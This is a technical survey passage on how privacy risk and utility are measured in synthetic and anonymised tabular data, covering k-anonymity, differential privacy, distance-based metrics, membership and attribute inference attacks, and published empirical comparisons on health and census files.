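PRAM is the one case in which a value of k is enough to limit singling out, because the setting that determines k also determines ε. For k = 2 in a file of 2,458,285 people, ε is 7.36. At that ε, a description that fits one person in a trillion isolates someone with probability at most 0.4%, compared with about one in 400,000 by chance. If the data holder leaves some columns unrandomised, rare combinations of values in those columns have no protection.

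Noise sized to the distance between a record and its neighbours can fail to hide the record among them when there are many attributes. With 100 attributes and noise as large as the distance to Ann's neighbours, almost nobody else fits her released row as well as she does. An attacker who knows the noise level can describe a small region around that row that contains only Ann. Chawla and colleagues would not count this as isolating her, because her neighbours are only slightly further from the row than she is. Cohen and Nissim would count it if a random person is unlikely enough to fall in the region.

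Exact group statistics raise a different problem. Cohen and Nissim prove that publishing one exact count is secure against predicate singling out, but slightly more than log n counts can be enough to isolate someone almost every time. Group averages and covariances involve many exact numbers, so releasing them together may be unsafe even if each number is safe on its own. k-anonymity has the same weakness when a data holder publishes overlapping files. If Ann is in a group of five in each of two files, and nobody else is in both groups, the two files together single her out. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez acknowledge this and say that no other privacy model handles repeated releases better than DP, although its privacy losses also add up.

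The last row of the table shows why ordinary k-anonymity can fail to prevent singling out. When ranges are fixed and each group needs at least k sampled rows, a group is likely to survive only if its description is fairly common, so the release does not give the attacker a rare description to refine. Most k-anonymisation methods instead fit narrow ranges around whichever k people happen to be similar, which can produce rare descriptions.

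Among the neural generators, DP-TLDM cannot claim this protection, because its privacy proof does not cover the diffusion model.

### Judging the model as well as the released file

All these results concern the mechanism, but data holders often assess only one finished dataset. Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that assessing a single dataset no longer matches how people use synthetic data. Early products fitted a model, released one dataset and discarded the model. Newer ones often let customers query the model, request records with chosen characteristics and generate as many datasets as they like.

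A single dataset can then be misleading. Suppose a model has memorised Ann's record and returns it on average once in every 10,000 rows. About 90% of test files of 1,000 rows will not contain her record, but a customer who generates 100,000 rows will receive it about ten times.

Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore match each legal risk to an attack on the model. For singling out, the attacker queries the model repeatedly, looks for unusually specific or persistent records, and checks whether the model behaves differently when a suspected person's record is absent from the training data. They use membership inference for linkability. They use attribute inference for the inference risk, counting only what the model reveals because the person was in the training data. An attack that reconstructs whole records is evidence of all three risks.

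The attacks match the legal criteria only loosely in places. Membership inference connects a person to the training data, whereas the legal criterion concerns two records about the same person, and the EDPB's draft discusses membership under inference. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe their list of attacks as incomplete and say that resisting them does not rule out every form of singling out. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the data are anonymous, though a successful one is good evidence that they are not.

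They conclude that synthetic data alone is not anonymous enough, and that DP can reduce all three risks to an acceptable level if the data holder applies it properly. They set no threshold for ε and report that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20. For a description that fits one person in five billion, that range runs from a very strict limit to no limit.

Their argument is strongest when outsiders can query the model. If the data holder deletes the model after publishing one file, the EDPB's draft lets the assessment take the lack of access into account. The data holder then has to show that this file identifies nobody, and cannot reuse the finding for another file from the same generator. A DP guarantee for the model, by contrast, covers every file it produces.

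## How are privacy and utility measured?

Many generators have no differential privacy (DP) proof, and a large ε guarantees little privacy, so data holders test their synthetic data, often by attacking it themselves. A stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed, so a measured risk is at best a lower bound. Utility always needs measuring, because analysts can't infer the data's accuracy from a privacy guarantee.

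### Distance to the closest real record

The most common privacy measure is the *distance to closest record* (DCR), the distance from a synthetic record to the most similar real one. Suppose the only attributes are age, with its 80-year range scaled to 1, and sex, where a mismatch counts as 1. A synthetic woman of 42 is then at distance 2/80 = 0.025 from a real woman of 40 and 1.025 from a real man of 40.

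Common types of people always have close matches, so a small distance means little by itself. Most versions compare it with distances to *held-out* records, real records that the generator never saw. If half the real records are used for training and half are held out, a generator that has learned only general patterns should produce records that are closer to a training record than to a held-out one about 50% of the time. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* proposes this share as a measure of risk, and 620 out of 1,000 synthetic records would be a warning. When the split is unequal, *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) subtracts the share expected by chance. If 80% of the real records are in the training set, a share of 85% gives a score of 5 percentage points.

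Many commercial products use a pass/fail test based on the distances from synthetic to training records. A release passes if the 5th percentile of these distances, the value that 5% of them fall below, is at least as large as the same percentile for held-out records. A file of 1,000 rows can therefore contain 40 near-copies of real people's records and still pass if the other 960 rows are far enough from the training records. *SynthEval* (2024), a testing framework, uses medians, which are even less sensitive to a few copies.

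### Why counting identical records is a poor test

The most direct way to apply k-anonymity to synthetic data is to count how many synthetic rows share each combination of quasi-identifiers. Boudewijn and colleagues mention generators based on decision trees that can guarantee at least k such rows on average. But this count doesn't measure how many real people the rows are based on, so a generator that copied the only patient with a rare disease in its training data at least k times would pass.

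Companies more often count the synthetic records that exactly match a real one. This number depends mainly on how detailed the table is. If 100,000 people share 1,000 combinations of coarse attributes, almost every realistic synthetic record matches a real one, usually harmlessly. If the table includes hospital bills, a generator could copy every patient's record, change each bill by one cent, and produce no exact matches.

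Another option is to count only matches with people who are unique in the training data. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, point out that such a person may not be unique in the population, and that the matching synthetic row may have different sensitive values. People who are not unique can also be at risk, so the count is only a lower bound.

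### Membership inference

*Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* uses a simple membership inference attack, in which the attacker guesses that a person's record was in the training data if some synthetic record differs from it in at most a set number of attributes.

The strongest attacks use *shadow models*. The intruder trains many copies of the generator on similar data, half of them with Ann's record and half without, then trains a classifier to recognise the output of the models that had her record. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 shadow models for each target in *The DCR Delusion*. Their classifier uses counts of the synthetic records that match the target on random subsets of attributes, so it can detect the influence of Ann's record even if no synthetic record resembles her as a whole.

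Researchers usually score such attacks by AUC, the probability that a release made with Ann's record gets a higher score than one made without it. Suppose two releases with her record score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.7 and 0.2. The release with her record scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Another common score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" guesses that are right) and recall (the share of members the attack finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 depends heavily on the share of candidates who are members. An intruder who calls everybody a member gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of them are, and 0.18 if a tenth are. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend reporting F1 relative to guessing. If a tenth of the candidates are members and an attack has an F1 of 0.35, its relative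 score is (0.35 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.21.

### Attribute inference and the control group

In an attribute inference attack, the intruder knows some of Ann's attributes, finds the synthetic record that matches them best, and guesses her diagnosis from it. A correct guess does not necessarily mean that her real record leaked, because any useful synthetic file also helps an intruder guess the diagnoses of people who were never in the real file.

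Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, use a control group to separate leakage from ordinary prediction. Several of them worked for Statice, a company that sells synthetic data. Their open-source tool, *Anonymeter*, runs the same attack on people in the training data and on held-out people. If the success rates are r_train and r_control, the risk is

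R = (r_train − r_control)/(1 − r_control).

Suppose the intruder guesses correctly for 70% of the training group and 60% of the control group. General patterns explain the 60%, and leakage accounts for 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so R = 10/40 = 0.25. With rates of 90% and 80%, the same 10-point gap gives R = 0.5, because only 20 points remain above the control group's rate.

Anonymeter also makes random guesses. If the attack does no better than these, the tool marks the result as invalid instead of reporting zero risk.

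Besides attribute inference, the tool tests singling out and linkability, the other two risks that European regulators associate with anonymisation. To test singling out, it looks for values or combinations that occur only once in the synthetic data and predicts that each also fits exactly one real person. To test linkability, it assumes that an intruder has two files about the same people, such as one with sex and postcode and another with age and number of heart attacks. It finds the synthetic record closest to a person's entry in each file. If both entries have the same closest record, the intruder can use it to connect them.

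### What Anonymeter's tests found

Giomi and colleagues first created leaks of known size by mixing training records into a file of other real records. The reported risk was about zero when nothing leaked and rose in proportion to the leak. When the intruder knew 10 to 20 attributes, the risk generally matched the leaked fraction. Linkability risk on the Adult census file was an exception, staying at or below 20% even for large leaks, probably because the file has few columns and many people share the same values.

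They then tested data from a GAN on three datasets. The average risk was 0.3% to 5.5% for singling out, 1% to 3% for inference, and at most 0.3% for linkability. Training with noisy gradients reduced all three averages on two datasets, even though ε was about 30, but the reductions in singling out were within the margin of error. Giomi and colleagues take the low linkability as evidence that synthetic data break the links between records. For the Adult file, the planted leaks suggest another explanation, that the test detects little there.

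Averages can also hide a few badly exposed people. Each attack made 2,000 guesses, using randomly chosen targets or, for singling out, randomly chosen descriptions. Suppose an inference attack normally succeeds 20% of the time, but the release fully exposes ten of its 2,000 targets. Those ten raise the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, well within the sampling error of about 1.8 points. A data holder worried about particular people can aim the attacks at them instead.

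### The case against similarity scores

*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) surveyed twelve synthetic data companies and found that six did not support differential privacy (DP) and relied on similarity scores or filters instead. The usual scores are the number of exact matches, the distance from a synthetic record to the closest real record (DCR), and the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest real records.

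A data holder can easily construct harmful releases that pass all three tests. One such release consists of the held-out records themselves. The tests use these records' distances to the training data as their benchmark, so the release passes even though it exposes half of the people. Another release contains every outlier in the training data, very slightly altered, and many copies of one harmless record. The copies dominate the statistics, so this release also passes.

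The scores can also leak information. Some companies let customers generate data, edit them and score the edited version. An intruder can score a synthetic dataset, add Ann's record, and score it again. If the number of exact matches changes, her record was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that this attack had a perfect AUC of 1 against five generators and took less than a second. Three established attacks mostly had AUCs below 0.66, and some runs took more than 120 hours.

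Their main attack, *ReconSyn*, reconstructs unusual training records without prior knowledge of them. The intruder generates synthetic records and selects those in sparsely populated regions as candidates. To learn how close a candidate is to the training data, the intruder submits it with 100 copies of a common record whose distance is already known. For example, if the score is an average and each copy differs from its nearest training record in one attribute, a total distance of 102 across the 101 records means the candidate differs in two. The intruder then alters the candidate one attribute at a time, keeping the changes that bring it closer, until the distance is zero.

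ReconSyn recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data with up to 5,000 queries to the generator. Training the generator with DP does not prevent the attack, because the service computes the scores from the real data without adding noise.

Both attacks require a service that scores any data the intruder submits, so they don't work against a hospital that publishes one file. However, Yao, Ganev and colleagues found that ordinary releases can also leak information despite passing the tests. Every synthetic dataset passed in seven of their nine combinations of dataset and generator. In one of these seven, a Bayesian network trained on 1,000 Adult records, membership inference reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 people and at least 0.6 for 200.

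The most exposed person was the only one in the Adult file born in the Netherlands. GANs trained with this person's record produced that country in 92% of releases, and GANs trained without it never did. DCR did not detect the leak because country of birth is only one of 15 attributes. The synthetic records that listed the Netherlands were not the ones closest to the person's real record.

Some researchers defend similarity scores. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) calls DCR "quantitative and easily interpretable". Boudewijn and colleagues, some of whom worked for the synthetic data company Aindo, suggested that distances should predict attack success very reliably, since most attacks rely on similar records or machine learning.

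Aindo's own researchers later found otherwise. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) trained generators on two different groups of people, then trained a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart. If the classifier can also tell the two groups of real people apart, the synthetic data have leaked information about them. This method consistently detected a risk in 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, whereas DCR did so in only three. It needs two training runs, compared with 1,200 for the shadow-model attack they used.

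DCR is still a fast check for wholesale copying, and a bad result is a good reason to investigate, but passing is very weak evidence of safety. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) notes that DCR also overstates the risk when many real people are alike. The paper criticises membership inference attacks too, as either unrealistic or too weak to distinguish between generators. Shadow models, for example, usually require a large sample of similar real records, which many intruders don't have.

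### The expert consensus

Pilgram and colleagues asked a panel of privacy specialists to rate recommendations over three rounds, and the panel agreed on ten. It advised against using similarity scores on their own. It said data holders should instead measure membership and attribute inference for all records, not just those preselected as "vulnerable". To evaluate a model, they should report results both for individual synthetic datasets and across several.

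The panel also recommended basing attacks on the attributes that an intruder could plausibly know. Using every attribute can understate the risk. In simulations on ten health datasets, Pilgram and colleagues found that membership attacks based on exact matches became less successful on average as they used more attributes, because synthetic records rarely match a person on all of them.

A membership test should also match the harm the data holder is worried about. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in a city. If an intruder chooses targets from that group, 46% of the targets are in the data, but the intruder already knows they have HIV. An intruder who chooses from all 322,835 young people could learn who has HIV, but only 0.3% of those targets are in the data. Most tests simulate the intruder who already knows the diagnosis, although researchers often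 justify these tests by the danger of revealing a diagnosis.

For attribute inference, the panel recommended a control group, as in Anonymeter, and a check of how accurate the guesses are. An AUC of 0.9 for people in the data and 0.6 for others indicates a serious leak. AUCs of 0.4 and 0.1 have the same gap, but the intruder does worse than chance for both groups.

The panel's position on DP is more debatable. It agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of risk unless it is close to zero, and that differentially private data need the same tests as any other synthetic data. But ε has a clear meaning at moderate values. If an intruder starts with even odds that Ann is in the data, ε-DP limits their confidence to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. No attack-based test can provide such a limit. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so testing is much more informative.

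The panel did not agree on a threshold for acceptable risk. It was uncertain about a proposed limit of 0.2 for the relative F1 score, so a score such as the 0.21 calculated above does not establish whether a release is safe.

### Measuring utility

The simplest utility measures compare the distribution of each attribute in the real and synthetic data. Suppose four real people are aged 20, 30, 40 and 50, and four synthetic people are aged 20, 30, 45 and 55. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average shift needed to turn one set of ages into the other. Here it is (0 + 0 + 5 + 5)/4 = 2.5 years. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap, at any age, between the shares of real and synthetic people who are that age or younger. At age 40 these shares are 75% and 50%, so the statistic is 0.25.

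A file can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless. For example, shuffling each column separately preserves every column's distribution exactly but destroys the relations between attributes. Giomi and colleagues therefore also compare pairs of attributes, and count how many real and synthetic rows satisfy random combinations of conditions.

Another way to measure utility is to train a classifier on the synthetic data and test it on real data. Suppose a classifier trained on real data predicts a diagnosis with 85% accuracy, one trained on synthetic data reaches 80%, and always guessing the most common diagnosis gives 75%. The synthetic data have preserved half of the improvement over guessing, so comparing only 80% with 85% would overstate their utility. The test records should not be among those used to train the generator, because a generator that memorises records would then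 appear more useful than it is. The result applies only to this prediction task.

Researchers who estimate an effect from synthetic data need to know whether they would reach the same conclusion from the real data. A common measure is the overlap between the two confidence intervals. If the real data give an interval from 1.8 to 2.6 and the synthetic data give one from 2.2 to 3.2, the intervals overlap from 2.2 to 2.6. This is 50% of the real interval and 40% of the synthetic one, so the average overlap is 45%.

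Confidence intervals computed from synthetic data can be misleadingly narrow, because a generator can produce any number of rows. Treating 100,000 synthetic rows as 100,000 people makes an interval about a tenth as wide as one from 1,000 real people, but the extra rows add no information about the population. Any error in the model remains, so the narrow interval can easily miss the true value.

Some checks depend on the subject matter. Thees, Müller and Templ (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, count the synthetic households that consist only of children. In the Austrian income survey they use, there should be none.

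### Risk-utility maps

A risk-utility map plots each candidate release as a point, with measured risk on one axis and utility on the other. One release *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The releases that no other release dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, or trade-off curve. A data holder can set a maximum acceptable risk and choose the most useful release within that limit.

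A single map can hide differences between types of risk, as these three hypothetical releases show.

| Release | Utility | Membership risk | Attribute risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10% | 30% |
| B | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| C | 70 | 20% | 90% |

A data holder who compares A and B only on a map of utility and membership risk would discard B, because A dominates it there. But B has only a third of A's attribute risk, and attribute risk may matter more than membership risk if the file contains diagnoses. Pairing each of five risk measures with each of five utility measures gives 25 such maps.

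Combining the measures into one score creates a different problem, because the result can depend on how the data holder scales them. If we average the two risks, A scores 20% and B scores 15%, so neither dominates the other. If we first rescale each risk so that its lowest observed value is 0 and its highest is 1, A averages 0.125 and B averages 0.5, so A dominates B. The change comes largely from C, whose very high attribute risk makes the rescaled difference between A and B on that measure small.

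Comparing releases on every measure separately avoids this problem, but with many measures almost every release is better than the others on some measure, so few can be ruled out. Thees and colleagues compare six types of chart that show many measures at once. They find that none is best for every purpose and recommend combining them. Some charts use principal component analysis, which summarises many measures in a few dimensions, to show which measures tend to rise and fall together. The data holder still has to decide which risks matter most, and a chart is no more reliable than its measures. For example, Thees and colleagues include DCR as a risk measure, so a release could look safe on that measure while leaking in ways DCR cannot detect.

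## What has the noise cost in experiments?

In files of about a thousand people, noise strong enough for a meaningful privacy guarantee has usually made results much less accurate. Larger files have lost much less accuracy on average, but their results for rare events and small groups can still be poor. Researchers disagree about whether synthetic data offers a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than k-anonymity, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up their tests.

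### A test that favoured k-anonymity

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, compared k-anonymity with synthetic data on hospital records from Texas. For k-anonymity, they followed a procedure from England's National Health Service (NHS). They merged detailed categories, removed rare ones, capped every number at its 95th percentile, and deleted a row if fewer than ten patients shared its demographic values. The synthetic data came from BayNet, a Bayesian network without noise, and PrivBayes, the same kind of network with noise calibrated to a chosen ε.

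They then trained classifiers to predict a patient's risk of dying on a five-level scale and tested them on real patients from the following year. With 1,000 training patients, accuracy was 72.2% for the original data, 70.5% for the k-anonymised data and 68.0% for BayNet. PrivBayes reached only 62.0%, even with the weak privacy guarantee of ε = 10. It also distorted simple counts, overstating the share of patients in the lowest risk level by 3 percentage points at ε = 10 and by about 15 at ε = 0.1.

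To measure privacy, Stadler and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on five outliers, such as patients with very high bills. They scored each attack by its *advantage*, which is how much more often it classifies a patient as in the data when that is true than when it is false. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. k-anonymity protected two of the five well, because the procedure tended to delete their rows. For each of the other three, at least one attack had an advantage of 0.7 or more. BayNet lowered this to 0.52 or less, and PrivBayes lowered it further, to 0.23 at ε = 10 and 0.03 at ε = 1 for one of the three.

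Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than older methods and that its effects are harder to predict. Their first conclusion goes a little beyond these results, because k-anonymity kept more accuracy but the synthetic data protected more of the outliers, so neither was better on both.

The evidence for unpredictability is stronger. k-Anonymity completely protected one patient against a certain attack, but the same attack had an advantage of 0.38 against that patient in BayNet's data. On the Adult census file, Stadler and colleagues also tested a model that draws every column independently and so should reveal nothing about correlations. An attack based on correlations still had an advantage of more than 0.68 against one person, while the best attack based on simple summary statistics reached 0.36.

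### The price of not looking at the data

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the differential privacy (DP) requirement that a generator not take the range of a numerical attribute directly from the private records. The standard software for PrivBayes did so. If Ann has the highest hospital bill in the file, her bill stretches the range, and the synthetic bills reveal her presence. At ε = 0.1, DP should keep any attack's advantage below about 0.1, but with this software it was above 0.9 for two of the five Texas outliers.

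Stadler and colleagues fixed this by taking the ranges from other patients' records, which brought most of the outliers within the limit. But the synthetic bills became very inaccurate. The average accommodation charge was about $10,000 in the real samples and more than $200,000 in BayNet's data. A likely cause is that the software divides each range into 25 bins. If the range runs into the millions, almost everybody falls into the lowest bin, and a value drawn at random from that bin is usually far too high. Noise can't be the cause, because BayNet doesn't add any.

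When the generators used the private ranges instead, the average error in this charge fell from $215,000 to $9,000 for BayNet and from $621,000 to $34,000 for PrivBayes at ε = 10. But three of the five outliers were then exposed at every ε, with an advantage of at least 0.65. A data holder can avoid much of this dilemma by choosing a sensible cap in advance from public information, but this loses the highest bills.

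### A reanalysis that reversed the ranking

*Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on the Texas data and found that some synthetic data did better than k-anonymity. For both studies, the table shows how accurately classifiers trained on about 1,000 patients predicted the risk of dying.

| Released data | Stadler and colleagues | Sarmin and colleagues |
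|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity, k = 10 | 70.5% | 65% |
| BayNet | 68.0% | 72% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 65% |

The results differ partly because the studies prepared their data differently. Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before k-anonymising but not before generating synthetic data, although the NHS recipe recommends capping for both. Sarmin and colleagues capped them for both, which is fairer and could explain BayNet's improvement. Capping doesn't explain why the k-anonymised data did worse, since both studies capped extreme values before k-anonymising. The studies also used different test patients and different software for PrivBayes.

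The results also depend on the k-anonymiser, which here deletes every row in a group smaller than k, so a file of 1,000 patients shrinks quickly as k rises. Accuracy fell from 68% at k = 5 to 64% at k = 20, which is about what a classifier would get by always guessing the most common risk level. Sarmin and colleagues did not test established methods such as Mondrian, which merge small groups instead of deleting them, and they say their results don't show whether synthetic data beats k-anonymity in general.

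Most of the synthetic data was no more useful for this task. PATE-GAN, a GAN with DP, and the diffusion model TabDDPM each reached at most 63%. PrivBayes reached 46% at ε = 1 and 23% at ε = 0.1. Only BayNet, which has no privacy guarantee, clearly beat k-anonymity on accuracy.

The privacy comparison is harder to accept. Sarmin and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier trained on the released data. For k-anonymity, they tried to identify the rows used to train the classifier, but for synthetic data they tried to identify the original patients, whom the classifier had never seen. Classifiers often behave differently on their own training rows, so this design makes k-anonymity look worse. The attack's advantage was 0.78 for k-anonymity with k = 10 and between 0.65 and 0.71 for BayNet.

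The same attack had an advantage of 0.75 against PrivBayes at ε = 0.1, which is impossible if the guarantee holds and the two groups of patients are comparable. Either the software failed to provide the guarantee, or the attack detected some difference between the groups unrelated to who was in the training data. In both cases, the scores are poor evidence about the method.

### Who was right about the broken guarantee?

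Sarmin and colleagues also dispute that the original PrivBayes software violated DP. They argue that the limit on an attack's advantage applies only if the data with and without the target follow the same distribution, which isn't true when the target is an extreme outlier. This is mistaken, because DP has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, however extreme that record is. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) also reports finding and fixing a bug that broke the DP guarantee in the same software package, though Oprisanu worked on both studies.

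Sarmin and colleagues' point about outliers has merit for a different question, which is whether an intruder can tell one outlier from another. Stadler and colleagues compared files that contained the target with files that had a random patient instead, who was rarely an outlier. An attack could therefore succeed by detecting that someone in the file had an enormous bill. When Sarmin and colleagues put a different outlier in the comparison files, the attack produced false positives much more often. An intruder who knows of several such patients therefore can't be sure which one is in the file. If Ann is the only such patient, Stadler and colleagues' result still applies to her.

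With both capping and another outlier in the comparison files, Sarmin and colleagues counted how many of the five outliers the attack could detect with at least 60% of its "yes" guesses correct. It detected three at k = 10 and none in any of the synthetic data. This is better evidence for synthetic data than the attack on classifiers, but it covers only five patients.

### Clinical results in small files

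More recent studies have tested whether researchers would reach the same medical conclusions from protected data. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* (Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1,727 German patients with blood clots in their veins. The original analysis compared two types of blood thinner by calculating a hazard ratio, which is the death rate with the newer type divided by the death rate with the older type, adjusted for differences between the patients.

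The study included two k-anonymous versions of the data, both with k = 2 and a loose form of t-closeness. One protected all 39 attributes, and the other only the 16 that a risk assessment had marked as identifying or sensitive. The synthetic version came from a neural generator made by MOSTLY AI, which also took part in the study. None of the versions used DP, so the results show what data holders lose even without calibrated noise.

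| Version | Patients | Deaths | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | Attack advantage, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,727 | 63 | 1.26 (0.69 to 2.31) | 0.36 |
| k = 2, all attributes | 1,099 | 22 | 2.20 (0.51 to 9.52) | below 0.01 |
| k = 2, selected attributes | 1,333 | 31 | 2.05 (0.78 to 5.36) | 0.03 |
| Synthetic | 1,727 | 64 | 1.09 (0.61 to 1.92) | 0.14 |

No version of the data shows a clear difference between the treatments, which agrees with the original study. But k-anonymity removed more than half of the deaths from the data, so the intervals widened. The synthetic data gave an interval about as narrow as the original, but that interval doesn't reflect the errors the generator added.

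The results were worse for major bleeding, which was rarer. Among patients on the older blood thinner, the number of cases fell from 12 to 6 in the synthetic data, and the hazard ratio rose from 1.23 to 2.15. The version that protected all attributes had no cases in that group, so the hazard ratio was impossible to calculate. Halilovic and colleagues recommend deriving clinical evidence from the original data when a file is this small and detailed.

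The synthetic data also had a slightly higher measured risk. When the attacks could use every attribute, singling out by a single attribute succeeded for 23.5% of guesses about people in the training data and 3.7% of guesses about a control group. The resulting risk score was 0.21, compared with zero for both k-anonymous versions.

Pau, Bachot and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of anonymization techniques regarding statistical reproducibility*, gave the records of 315 breast cancer patients to four providers, each of which used its own method and decided how strongly to alter the data. The researchers then tried to repeat the original analyses on the altered data. The last column is based on how often a category contained a single patient, which was 15.5% in the original data.

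| Method | Analyses that could be repeated | Analyses with similar results | Singling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive synthetic data | 67.8% | 22.4% | 5.5% |
| Self-service tool | 94.3% | 77.6% | 9.1% |
| Generalisation | 86.2% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| Avatars | 100% | 63.2% | 6.4% |

The synthetic generator did badly with so few patients. All the treated patients in the real data had received the drug trastuzumab, but only about 10% of those in the synthetic data had. Avatars, which average each patient's nearest neighbours, still allowed every analysis to be run but changed more of the results than generalisation did.

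The self-service tool got all the regression and survival results right, yet raised the average body mass index from 26 to about 50 million. This happened because it left 11 of the 18 distributions that Pau and colleagues checked unchanged and badly distorted a few others. Its high score therefore partly reflects columns that it didn't protect. The providers aimed for different levels of privacy, so we can't use the table to determine which method loses the least accuracy at the same risk.

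Files with fewer attributes have been easier to protect. *Comparison of Three Anonymization Tools for a Health Fitness Study* (Halilovic et al., 2025) tested k-anonymity, CTGAN and SynDiffix on data covering 713 people and eight attributes. CTGAN is a GAN without calibrated noise, while SynDiffix combines aggregation and deletion with added noise. All three protected well against attribute inference. CTGAN did not preserve the fitness study's main conclusions, but k-anonymity and SynDiffix did, so noise was compatible with useful results here.

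### Discoveries that come from the noise

Noise can also produce convincing false results. In *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024) drew two groups from the same distribution, generated synthetic data with DP, and tested whether the groups differed. They repeated each setting 1,000 times, with original files of 50 to 20,000 records. At the usual significance level, a valid test finds a false difference at most 5% of the time.

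| Generator | How often the test found a false difference |
|---|---|
| Histogram with Laplace noise | far above 5% when ε was below 5, but about 5% at ε = 1 with 20,000 records |
| Private-PGM, a graphical model fitted to noisy counts | the same pattern |
| MWEM, which corrects a uniform distribution in noisy steps | above 5% even at ε = 10 |
| GAN with noisy gradients | very often, and more often as ε rose from 1 to 10 |
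| Smoothed histogram | about 5% or less at every ε |

In one example, a test on 500 records found no difference between two groups (p = 0.90). After Laplace noise was added at ε = 0.1, the test gave p = 0.00002. A rough calculation shows why. Each group had 250 people and a histogram of 100 bins, about 87 of which were practically empty. If the noise has a scale of 10, half of the empty bins receive a positive count, averaging 10. Setting negative counts to zero then leaves more than 400 invented people in each group. These invented people fall in different bins in the two groups, so the test finds a difference.

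The GAN's result seems backwards because a higher ε normally means less noise. In this experiment, though, a higher ε meant more training steps, with the same amount of noise in each. The extra training apparently strengthened accidental differences between the groups instead of removing them.

The smoothed histogram avoids false discoveries by adding the same amount to every bin, which pulls both groups towards a uniform distribution but also hides real differences. In a test on body mass index and heart disease, with 20,000 original records, its synthetic data reliably showed the real difference only when ε was at least 5 and the synthetic file had 500 or 1,000 rows.

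A low rate of missed discoveries can therefore be misleading. In simulated data on prostate cancer, tests on the synthetic records often detected real differences at a higher rate than tests on the original records, because they tended to give significant results whether or not a difference existed.

If researchers need only a few analyses, a data holder can run differentially private tests directly on the real data. One such test kept false discoveries at about 5% for every file size and ε tested. On real data from 500 prostate cancer patients, it detected a known difference in a blood marker at ε = 1, while detecting it in synthetic data from Private-PGM usually required ε = 5. Synthetic data is worth the extra loss of utility mainly when the data holder can't predict what researchers will want to analyse.

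### Outliers and small groups

DP limits one person's influence, which also limits what analysts can learn from an unusual person. Stadler and colleagues measured the privacy and accuracy effects on the same patients. Including one outlier in the Texas data made predictions for a similar patient 19 percentage points more accurate. The k-anonymised data preserved this accuracy gain, but an attack could detect the outlier with an advantage of at least 0.7. PrivBayes at ε = 1 lowered the advantage to 0.23 or less but also cut the accuracy gain to 2 points.

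A large enough group can still stand out despite the noise. Laplace noise of scale 2 changes a count by 2 on average, which is 20% of a group of ten and 0.2% of a group of a thousand. Ganev and colleagues studied the effect on minorities using three DP generators, with ε from 0.01 to 100. In the Adult census file, the smaller income class made up 24% of the records, and in the Texas data, patients with long hospital stays made up 19.5%.

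PrivBayes made class sizes more equal as ε fell, which Ganev and colleagues call a Robin Hood effect. PrivBayes sets negative noisy counts to zero, which inflates small counts on average. With noise of scale 10, a true count of 2 becomes about 6 on average, while a count of 1,000 still averages 1,000.

PATE-GAN usually did the opposite, a Matthew effect, in which the larger class gained and the smaller one lost. It splits the real records among several discriminators, called teachers, and adds noise to their votes on which synthetic records look real. If a group is small, each teacher gets few of its records and may not learn to recognise them. When Ganev and colleagues reduced the number of eights in a file of handwritten digits to a tenth of the largest class, PATE-GAN produced no eights at all. It failed even without noise, so DP was not the only cause.

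As ε fell, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more precision for the smaller class than for the larger one, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk the smaller class. The extra minority records that PrivBayes generates come largely from noise, so they contain little information about the people they are supposed to represent. At low ε, PATE-GAN also exaggerated the relation between subgroup membership and the outcome, which could lead an analyst to see a disparity that isn't there.

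Larger classes could also lose accuracy if they resembled a smaller one. Average accuracy can hide these losses, so a data holder has to measure each group separately to know whether the data still represent minorities.

### What makes the cost rise or fall

The utility lost to noise depends most on file size. In the experiment by Stadler and colleagues, the difference between BayNet and PrivBayes at ε = 10 is roughly the loss due to noise. It was 6.0 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 0.5 points with 5,000. The difference between BayNet and the original data grew slightly, from 4.2 to 5.3 points, so in the larger file nearly all the loss came from the model. The American Community Survey results were similar, with hundreds of thousands of records and a much stricter ε for the network.

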